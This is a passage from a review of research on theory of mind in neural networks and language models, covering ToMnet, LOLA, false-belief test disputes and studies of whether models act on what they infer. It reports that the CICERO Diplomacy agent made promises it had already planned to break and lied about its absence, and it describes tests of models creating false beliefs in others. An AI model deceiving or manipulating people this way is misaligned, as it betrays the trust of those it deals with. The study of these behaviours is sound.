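More structure can also help networks. In *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) used a graph neural network, which represents a scene as items and the relations between them. They report the best results so far on three of the five tasks, with gains of up to 48.9 per cent, and their network could link a preference to a particular agent. Those gains must be over other neural networks, because the hand-built model left almost no room for improvement.

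Training from examples also takes a lot of data. Each of ToMnet's main experiments used 32 million examples, in two million batches of 16. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by Julian Jara-Ettinger that an infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months. Language models learn from far more varied material, but they may use shortcuts too. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way to find such shortcuts in theory of mind datasets.

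### Learning to model others while acting

ToMnet only observes other agents, whereas a teammate or opponent has to act on its predictions, and its actions may change how the others behave. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) adapts the design for teams. Its observer is a team member with only a partial view, and it predicts what several teammates want and will do next. Because the teammates respond to the observer, the network also receives a description of the observer's own priorities. A second network uses the first network's embeddings to generate plans for the whole team, and the system replans when events diverge from the current plan.

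In a simulated kitchen, an agent that replanned only when necessary saved resources without hurting the team's performance. Combining recent observations with inferences about teammates was crucial for adapting to them, especially when the agent knew nothing about them beforehand. The network learns from a known family of simulated agents, so these results do not show how it would cope with a person who behaves unlike any of them.

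An agent can also use its own policy as a model of others. In a method that Roberta Raileanu and colleagues proposed in 2018, an agent's policy takes its goal as an input. To infer a partner's goal, the agent guesses one, computes what it would do in the partner's position with that goal, compares the result with the partner's actual move, and adjusts the guess. This is a simple form of simulation theory. It needs no separate model of the partner, but it should work badly with a partner who would pursue the same goal differently from the agent.

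The other agent may also be learning. LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", is a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018 to take this into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

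V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

The added term is the change the other agent is about to make to improve its own reward, and η is the size of that step. The agent can therefore favour behaviour that leads the other to learn something useful.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners tended to end up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned to cooperate through tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's previous move. Aru and colleagues list tit-for-tat among their possible shortcuts, because following it requires remembering only one move. LOLA models the other agent during training, but the resulting policy may not contain a model of any other agent.

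### CICERO

CICERO, which researchers at Meta presented in *Science* in 2022, had to model people well enough to negotiate with them. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises.

CICERO first predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, using a network trained on human games. A planning algorithm then revised these predictions by assuming that players look after their own interests but still play roughly as people do. CICERO used the revised predictions to choose its own moves. It then gave a language model these moves and the ones it had planned for the player it was addressing, so that its messages would match its plan. Filters removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would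 have harmed CICERO's position.

CICERO played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. These results don't show how much of its success came from understanding people, because strong tactics also win games. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that CICERO was very good at strategy but still limited at persuasion and deception.

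Meta's researchers described CICERO as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise.

The dispute depends partly on what honesty requires. CICERO's design linked each message to its plan at the time, but it could drop the plan later if another looked better, and nothing made it keep a promise. Someone who sincerely promises help and later changes their mind has broken their word but has not lied. Park and colleagues argue that the promise to England was worse than that, because CICERO had already arranged the attack. They also report that after a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes,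 it told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. No planned move required that lie, so it probably came from imitating how people write to each other during games.

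## Do language models pass theory of mind tests, and what does passing show?

Language models pass the classic false-belief tests, and two models from 2026 outscored a small group of adults on a wider range of written stories. Researchers disagree about what this shows. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet specifically to predict other agents, whereas language models are trained to predict text. Any theory of mind they have would be a by-product of that training, but they may have learned only how such stories usually continue.

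Most of the evidence comes from static tests, in which a model reads a description of a scene and answers a question about it. These tests don't show whether a model would use its inferences when it has to act, so Sohail, Zhong and colleagues tested models in games instead (*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, 2026).

### The bag of popcorn

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, started the dispute in early 2023 with his paper *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He gave 40 false-belief tasks to several models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40 per cent of them, which he compared with the performance of children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, like six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved about 90 per cent.

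Some of the tasks resembled the Sally-Anne story. Others were "unexpected contents" tasks, which Josef Perner and colleagues devised for children in the 1980s. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, and she reads the label. The model must complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. When the sentence was about what she would see on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100 per cent.

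According to Hu and colleagues, Kosinski's controversial conclusion was that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic tests do not really measure it in people.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, rejected this choice in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took two of Kosinski's stories and changed details so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief. In one altered story, the bag is made of clear plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. The second story was about a cat that John puts in a basket and Mark moves to a box while John is away. The table lists all eight alterations:

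| Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
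| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

GPT-3.5's answers also depended on wording unrelated to Sam's beliefs. When Ullman asked it to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, "popcorn" became the more likely answer for the transparent bag, at 58 per cent. An accidental extra space in the story changed the answer back to "chocolate".

Ullman thinks such failures should count for more than the average score. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but cannot work out 213 × 261 has probably memorised its answers, so a score of 99 per cent would be misleading. The last row of the table suggests that GPT-3.5 might have memorised that people in these stories look where the object used to be.

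### Kosinski's controls

Kosinski made his test much harder in a revised version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). To each false-belief story he added three control stories, changed slightly to give the character a true belief. For example, Sam might look inside the bag, find that the label is correct, or hear from a cousin that it is wrong. He also added a reversed version of all four stories, so that a bag of chocolate had a popcorn label. Each story had one question about the facts and one about the belief, so a model had to give 16 correct answers to solve a single task. A model that chose at random between the two words would do this about once in 65,000 attempts.

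GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 per cent after Kosinski revised the stories to remove possible confounds, and to 20 per cent after he added the controls. The score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95 to 75 per cent. Much of GPT-3.5's earlier success could therefore have come from a simple rule, such as assuming the character is always wrong. That rule cannot explain GPT-4's score, because it fails every control.

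GPT-4 solved 90 per cent of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60 per cent of those like the Sally-Anne story. Kosinski compared its overall score with that of six-year-olds, using averages from 178 earlier studies. This comparison is rough because studies of children usually use less strict scoring.

Kosinski also replied to Ullman that a handful of failures on two of the 40 stories does not show how often a model fails. He added that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. GPT-3.5 may not have understood what "transparent" implies, just as underprivileged children once failed a question on an intelligence test because they did not know what a regatta was.

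In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) investigated this possibility by changing the transparent-container story in small steps. They found that models often did badly because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This partly supports Kosinski, but working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind. Difficulty with transparent containers also cannot explain why GPT-3.5 failed the story in which Sam wrote the label herself.

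### Comparing models with people

Natalie Shapira and colleagues published broader stress tests in 2023. Their title referred to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. According to *Brain in a Vat* (2023), they concluded that language models had some theory of mind but relied on shallow rules of thumb, so their success was not robust.

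*Brain in a Vat* also gives an example of a failure. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. If Natalie leaves the room before the move, ChatGPT correctly answers that she will look in box A. If she stays, ChatGPT gives the same answer. However, the story never states that she was watching, so its wording may partly explain the error.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave the same questions to models and adults. The study involved 1,907 people in total, of whom about 50 took each of the five main tests. Each model took every test in 15 separate chats. The hinting test asks what someone means by an indirect remark, such as a friend by a closed window who comments on the heat. The "strange stories" involve lies, manipulation and misunderstandings. The faux pas test is about people who say something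 hurtful without realising it. The models compared with people as follows:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | Same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

Cristina Becchio, one of the researchers, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the team had been convinced the models would fail. To check whether the models had memorised published questions, the team wrote new ones with the same logic. GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals.

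The faux pas results were misleading. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 often replied that the story did not make this clear. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not known, and did the same for the other stories, GPT-4 got every one right. They concluded that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

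Meta's LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It got the best score on the faux pas test despite doing worst on most of the others, but follow-up tests suggested that it was simply inclined to answer that people did not know things. That inclination raised its score because the expected answer to the key question is "no" in every faux pas story.

In a 2024 study, Winnie Street and colleagues compared models and adults on questions about higher-order beliefs. They reported that language models had reached adult performance on these too.

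### Tests that are harder to memorise

By this time, false-belief stories were so common online that a model might answer correctly from memory. As a precaution, a research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and Kosinski reports that the models he tested were trained on data collected before September 2021. The models could still have seen similar stories. Kosinski does not consider this a flaw, because children also seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories about people with different beliefs.

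Ullman chose not to provide a program for generating more altered stories, because developers could train a later model on its output. That model would then pass without anyone learning whether it could reason about beliefs. He apologised in a footnote for publishing the eight in his paper. A newer model that answers the transparent bag story correctly may have learned the answer from discussions of his paper.

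One alternative is to test models with conversations. In FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues released in 2023, participants join and leave a discussion, so each has heard only part of it. The model must work out what someone who was absent knows or believes. Models of the time did much worse than people. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study, based partly on these conversations, which found that models may identify what a character perceived but still have trouble inferring what the character believes from that.

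Another option is to have a program build the stories. ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues released in 2024, tracks what each character has seen and heard as it adds events, so it can compute the right answer. It also searches for stories that a given model gets wrong. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did very badly on the stories it found. Because the program selects for difficulty, these scores show that a model has weaknesses, but not how well it would do on a typical story.

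#### Listing everyone's beliefs

In addition to a final answer, Bawatneh and colleagues ask models to list what every character believes in each of 895 short stories, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model might correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly write that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he should expect Alice to think it is still in the box.

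The researchers compare the model's list with a reference list and calculate

F₁ = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's beliefs that match the reference list, and R is the share of the reference list that the model found. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, at 61.6 out of 100. The models were better at extracting plain facts from the stories than at working out what each character believed.

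In a second task, models label a list of beliefs they are given by seven properties, such as whether each belief is true and whether the story states or implies it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 86.0 per cent of labels correct. GPT-5, the newest of the ten models, reached 82.9 per cent. All ten had trouble telling whether information was private, shared between certain characters or public, scoring between 56 and 75 per cent.

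Models that listed beliefs well did not always do well on ordinary questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering multiple-choice-style benchmark questions about the same stories.

The scores for listing beliefs are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on other language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, although its lists for 21 trial stories had scored only 72.9 against lists written by people. GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched. When Llama 3.3 70B was the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the order of the models stayed almost the same.

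#### Adding pictures

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, tested models on 591 illustrated stories based on a set of tasks that psychologists use with children. The stories cover desires, emotions, sarcasm and moral judgement as well as beliefs. A model answers questions as each story unfolds, often with feedback in between, and gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. About two thirds of the stories make sense without the pictures. The table shows the percentage of stories that some of the models, and eight adult volunteers, got right:

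| | Text alone | Stories that require pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 93.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 87.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78.7 | 48.4 |
| Adults | 76.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B (2024) | 44.9 | 17.2 |

The adults answered only a sample of the stories. They sometimes overlooked details, read too much into a question or gave answers too short to earn credit, so their scores are not an upper limit on human ability. The models may also have had an advantage because another language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote the first drafts of the stories.

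In one of the hardest stories, a boy called Leo asks his mother for a toy car, then changes his mind and asks for a robot, but she doesn't hear the second request. The shop has run out of cars, so she buys a robot and apologises that the toy he asked for was sold out. Leo assumes she means the robot, so he is surprised when he opens the bag. Models often answered that Leo believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind, which would give him no reason for surprise. With text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 57 per cent of stories of this type completely right and GPT-5.4 got 48 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the adults.

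In a picture story, Marie asks her father to pack "the big cookie". There are three cookies, but he can see only the small and medium ones, so he will take the medium one. GPT-5.4 chose the largest. The researchers then told models that had made this mistake that he had taken the medium one, and asked why. The models suggested, for example, that the big cookie might be too large for a snack. The models may have misjudged what the father believed, or failed to see in the picture that the largest cookie was out of his view.

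Chen and colleagues conclude that language models do not yet have a consistent or robust theory of mind. The overall scores only weakly support this, because the best models did better than the adults tested. The pattern of errors is more informative. For instance, the adults got 40 per cent right on picture stories about intentions and Claude Opus 4.7 got 27 per cent, though this difference is based on eight people and could easily be due to chance.

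#### Remembering old beliefs

In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested whether models can track beliefs that change. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. Models answer four-option multiple-choice questions about what he believed before, what he believes now and when he changed his mind.

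The six models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, chose the right answer 63.9 per cent of the time for current beliefs, but only 27.7 per cent for earlier ones, where guessing would score 25 per cent. They correctly identified when the belief had changed 67.5 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1 per cent on earlier beliefs. In the restaurant example, one of the wrong answers is Alex's new belief, so a model that tended to choose the latest information would do worse than chance.

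Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models can represent beliefs but have difficulty retrieving old ones. Bloom and German similarly objected that the Sally-Anne task tests memory as well as theory of mind. Questions about ordinary facts that changed during a conversation, such as the price of a meal, could show whether the problem is specific to beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues did not test people or any of the leading models of 2026. Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.9 per cent on earlier beliefs, far above the two smaller Llama models, so more capable models might do better still.

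### How much a score can show

Passing a test is evidence of theory of mind only if a system without it would probably have failed. Suppose a model is equally likely to reason about beliefs or to rely on a shortcut. If a model that reasons would pass 90 per cent of the time and one that uses a shortcut 80 per cent, a pass raises the probability that the model reasons only from 50 to 53 per cent. If controls like Kosinski's reduce the shortcut's chance of passing to 10 per cent, a pass raises the probability that the model reasons to 90 per cent.

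Similarly, how much a failure shows depends on how often someone with theory of mind would fail. Ullman assumed that his alterations would not matter to people, but Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people on stories with such alterations, and the people failed half of them. The GPT models also did poorly, as in Ullman's study. Suppose a model is equally likely to be reasoning or using a shortcut, and that a model using a shortcut would fail an altered story 90 per cent of the time. If a model that reasons would fail only 10 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is reasoning from 50 to 10 per cent. If it would fail half the time, as those people did, the probability falls only to 36 per cent.

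The people tested may not have been trying very hard. Shapira told IEEE Spectrum that paid participants do not always perform as well as they could, which she considered a problem for such comparisons. But whether they were careless or the stories were confusing, nobody would conclude from their mistakes that they have no theory of mind. A lapse does not show that a person or a machine lacks an ability.

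Ullman argues that even if a future model passed every theory of mind test, researchers could doubt that it has theory of mind and still trust the same tests for children. Children learn from far less language than models do, and researchers have reason to think that children's minds work differently. People already take such background knowledge into account. For example, a customer can ignore a recorded message that says "have a nice day", but it would be rude to ignore a person who said it.

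Kosinski gives more weight to behaviour. He argues that machines may soon be indistinguishable from people in tracking mental states, or differ only in being better at it, and notes that Alan Turing considered the difference between having an ability and behaving as if one had it meaningless in practice. The two positions partly reflect different standards. High scores on new stories are good evidence that a model meets the prediction standard for stories of that kind. The stricter standard of Muchovej and colleagues also requires consistent answers across related questions. Evidence from a model's activations could help show how it arrives at those answers.

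Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend following researchers who study animals and young children, who have ruled out simpler explanations one at a time and gradually built a case from different kinds of evidence. Kosinski's controls ruled out some simple rules as explanations for models' success, but Pang and colleagues think further tests should also examine whether models succeed through learned associations.

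## Do language models use what they infer about others when they act?

Recent language models can use what they infer about others when a task is obviously about those inferences, but they often fail to use them otherwise. Psychologists testing people can usually assume that someone who makes a correct prediction will also act on it. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who expects her opponent to play rock will play paper.

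Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot assume language models use what they infer about others when they act. They call the ability to predict what others will do "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them "functional theory of mind". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference between the two the "knowing-doing gap".

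### An opponent who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues noticed the gap between what language models predict and how they act when they had models play rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move for 100 rounds. After a few rounds of rock, a model could predict that the next move would be rock, but it still chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

The researchers measured literal theory of mind by the percentage of moves a model predicted correctly, and functional theory of mind by its regret, the reward it missed by not playing as well as possible against this opponent. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss -1. Against constant rock, playing paper earns 1 point per round and choosing at random earns 0 on average, so a random player's regret is 1 per round. The researchers also calculated what each model's regret would have been if it had always played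 the best reply to its own prediction:

| System | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2, a model from 2023, predicted almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. One likely reason is that a system trained to predict text can easily continue a long run of the same word, while choosing a move also requires working out what each result is worth. After Meta trained Llama 2 further as a chatbot, it predicted slightly worse (92.1 per cent) and played slightly better (a regret of 0.86). Riemer and colleagues suggest that this extra training prepares a model for making decisions but takes it further from plain text prediction.

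Llama 3 70B played poorly even when the researchers told it what its opponent was about to play, so better predictions would not have solved the problem. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, nearly three times that of the simple learning program, which started without knowing the payoffs or anything about the opponent. The researchers think the model had difficulty reasoning over the long record of the game.

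By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, played almost perfectly although its predictions were often wrong. A player can learn that paper keeps winning without predicting rock, so good play against a simple opponent does not require an explicit model of that opponent. But against a tit-for-tat opponent, whose moves depended on DeepSeek's own, DeepSeek's regret rose to 0.91.

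The models that mixed their moves evenly were playing the game's Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But Riemer and colleagues argue that a strategy designed for the worst possible opponent does much worse than it could against real people, who rarely play perfectly. They accept that prediction alone is enough when a person will use it to make her own decision.

### From what someone knows to what she does

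A gap can also appear before a model has to act at all. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
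- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The stories never say outright that the person is unaware of the problem. The model has to work out for itself that nobody can see through the can. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models, where guessing would score 50:

| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
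| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score well below 50 cannot come from guessing. GPT-4o consistently judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, although it had just answered that she did not. The stories probably did not cause the low score, since Gu and colleagues kept only those for which three people agreed on what the character would do. They also report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than the models do.

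Telling a model to think step by step helped only a little. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous, that the neighbour would care about safety, and that he would therefore keep his distance and call animal control. Its reasoning left out that he did not know about the snake and would probably offer to help.

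A more specific reminder, the model's own answer about what the person knew, worked better. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent for predicting behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent for judging it. The model could evidently reason from Mary's ignorance to her behaviour, but usually did not unless reminded of it. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, which reached 82.8 per cent on behaviour but only 42.2 per cent on judgement.

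### Arranging what others believe

An agent may also use theory of mind to change what others think. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* by reversing the Sally-Anne task, which asks what a character believes. They gave models a belief to produce in a character and had them direct people and objects between rooms until the character held it. They adapted the tasks from ExploreToM, the story-generating program by Sclar and colleagues.

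In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. The order matters, because Olivia would see the laptop being moved if she were still in the break room. Other goals involved second-order beliefs, and some tasks combined two or three goals. The researchers set each of 120 combinations in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks.

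They also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task. In that version, a story has already produced the required beliefs, and the model has to answer every question about them correctly. The table shows the percentage of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs that some of the models, and a group of people, passed in each version:

| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
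| People | not tested | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions, but passed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5 when it had to act. A model can consider questions one at a time, but a plan must satisfy every goal at once, and a move that achieves one goal may undo another. GPT-5 passed about as many tasks by acting as by answering questions, but they were often different tasks. It passed 74 only by acting and 62 only by answering questions. Slater and colleagues cannot explain this, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format.

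People and models were both better at giving characters true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about six times as high for true beliefs, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for AI safety, because models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. However, false beliefs are also harder to produce, since the model must control what the character does not see. The models were also told which beliefs to produce, so their scores do not measure when a model would choose to mislead someone, which matters for judging the risk of manipulation.

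GPT-5 was the only model that outperformed the people, but its pass rates varied more across the five settings, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points compared with about 1 for people (calculated from the variances in the paper). Each setting contained only 120 tasks, so chance could account for much of GPT-5's variation. Across all the models, though, the same tasks were somewhat harder at the wedding reception than in a government building, and somewhat easier in the hotel. The goals were identical, so a system that reasoned only about who had seen what should have done equally well in every setting.

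### Agreeing on a word without talking

In Slater and colleagues' tasks, the characters do whatever the model tells them. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models with a partner that also has to think. Two copies of the same model each choose one of four words without communicating, and succeed only if they choose the same one. They need a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), which is an option that each expects the other to expect.

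In one of the ten scenarios, one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon. The words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other, which their instructions state.

When the two players know each other's professions, they should both choose "stitches", because it suits both. "Fabric" and "scalpel" each favour one player, and neither player has a reason to defer to the other. A model could also find "stitches" by looking for the word related to both professions, so success is weak evidence of theory of mind.

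When only the tailor knows the other's profession, the answer changes to "scalpel". The surgeon doesn't know that she is playing with a tailor, so "fabric" and "stitches" don't stand out to her as common ground, but she does know that her partner knows she is a surgeon. The tailor therefore has to choose the word that suits her profession rather than his own, and she has to rely on him to do so.

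When neither partner knows the other's profession, both should choose "bicycle", because it is a common word and the only one unrelated to the others. The tailor might be tempted by "fabric", but his partner has no reason to prefer it.

Rocca and colleagues ran each of the ten scenarios under all three conditions, using three prompts that asked for an answer alone, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about what the other player knew. With every prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word close to 100 per cent of the time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models did so only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when knowledge was unequal. Two players choosing at random would agree on that word about 6 per cent of the time, so these models were not simply guessing. The most common mistake was that the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew who he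 was.

When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded 10 to 30 per cent of the time with the prompt about the other player's knowledge, and almost never with the other prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without that prompt. Models generally chose the word that suited their own profession, and in many written explanations they wrongly assumed that the other player knew something that player had not been told. In other games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to agree, another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

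The results favour Gemini 3.1 Pro by an amount that is hard to measure, because it generated the scenarios from its own associations between words and professions and also judged the quality of every model's reasoning. The agreement rates do not depend on its judgements, but the analysis of errors does. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, who might not always choose "bicycle". A thoughtful player who knows nothing about her partner could choose "stitches" because it is related to two of the other words.

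### Asking for a prediction first

If a model can predict what others will do but does not use the prediction, one remedy is to ask for the prediction before the action. Riemer and colleagues tried this with Mixtral in rock, paper, scissors. In a question-and-answer format, its regret was 0.88 per round. When they had it predict the opponent's move first and gave it that prediction before it chose its own, its regret fell to 0.64. The predictions were right 92 per cent of the time, and if Mixtral had always played the move that beat the predicted one, its regret would have been 0.12.

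Sohail and colleagues got a much larger improvement in a different game. In each of 150 rounds, the model plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by anticipating the employer's choice. The employer is a program that tracks how often the employee works and accounts for how its own past choices affect what the employee expects.

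The researchers tested three models with and without the instruction to predict the employer's choice first. These are their average payoffs per round, in cents:

| Model | Without a prediction | With a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers, earned 26.6 without the instruction. Neither this nor GPT-4.1's higher payoff differed significantly from the average of about 27 for 67 people.

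However, the predictions did not have to be accurate to help. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice more often than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. The instruction may have helped partly by making the models change their choices more often. Without it, GPT-4.1 worked in only 5 per cent of rounds and hardly ever changed its choice, which an employer that learns could easily exploit. With it, GPT-4.1 worked in 47 per cent of rounds and changed its choice in 70 per cent. Groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more.

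It is also unclear how the predictions became actions. Sohail and colleagues describe the models as predicting the employer's choice and then making their own, but they write in a caption that the prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice". If a program made that selection, the experiment shows that GPT-4.1's predictions were useful, but not that GPT-4.1 could use them itself.

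They then tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek at rock, paper, scissors, replacing the moves with the letters J, Q and Z to avoid any bias towards familiar words. Each opponent was a program that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 of the level-k models described earlier. GPT-5 did better than people against all three opponents, and its score rose with the opponent's level, while people's scores fell slightly. DeepSeek did worse than people overall. Asking it to predict first did not change its average score, although its score fell less against the higher-level opponents.

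The researchers also compared the choices in the employment game with mathematical models of how players learn. The best fit for both people and GPT-5 was a model in which a player considers how her own moves affect her opponent's expectations. GPT-4.1's choices fitted this model only when the researchers asked for predictions. A language model might produce choices that fit the mathematical model through a different process.

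### Why the results differ

GPT-5 judged other people's behaviour correctly in only 40 per cent of Gu and colleagues' stories, yet it beat people at creating beliefs in others and at outguessing an opponent. One explanation is that some tasks make it more obvious what matters. Slater and colleagues give the model a belief to create as its goal, so it can hardly overlook beliefs, and in a game the opponent's choices obviously matter. Nothing in the story about Mary suggests that her knowledge is relevant, and the mould is the most striking detail. The effect of the reminder on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports this explanation, though nobody has reported the same test on GPT-5. A user who asks an assistant for help with an email to a colleague is unlikely to remind it what the colleague does not know.

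Telling a weaker model what everyone knows is not enough. Rocca and colleagues' instructions included this information, and most models still lost track of it. Almost all of those models were small, with 1 to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The models that played so badly against an opponent that always chose rock date from 2023 and 2024. The better results of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the gap narrows as models improve, but not steadily, since the older o1-preview predicted and judged behaviour better than GPT-5 in Gu and colleagues' stories. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

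The comparisons with people depend heavily on who was tested and how. Slater and colleagues recruited 40 people online and admitted only those who could pass two simple practice tasks, which should have raised the human score. In a pilot, people did worse than expected on the text version that the models used, so the researchers let participants drag characters between rooms on a screen instead. Only one person attempted each task, and professionals with a reason to succeed might do better.

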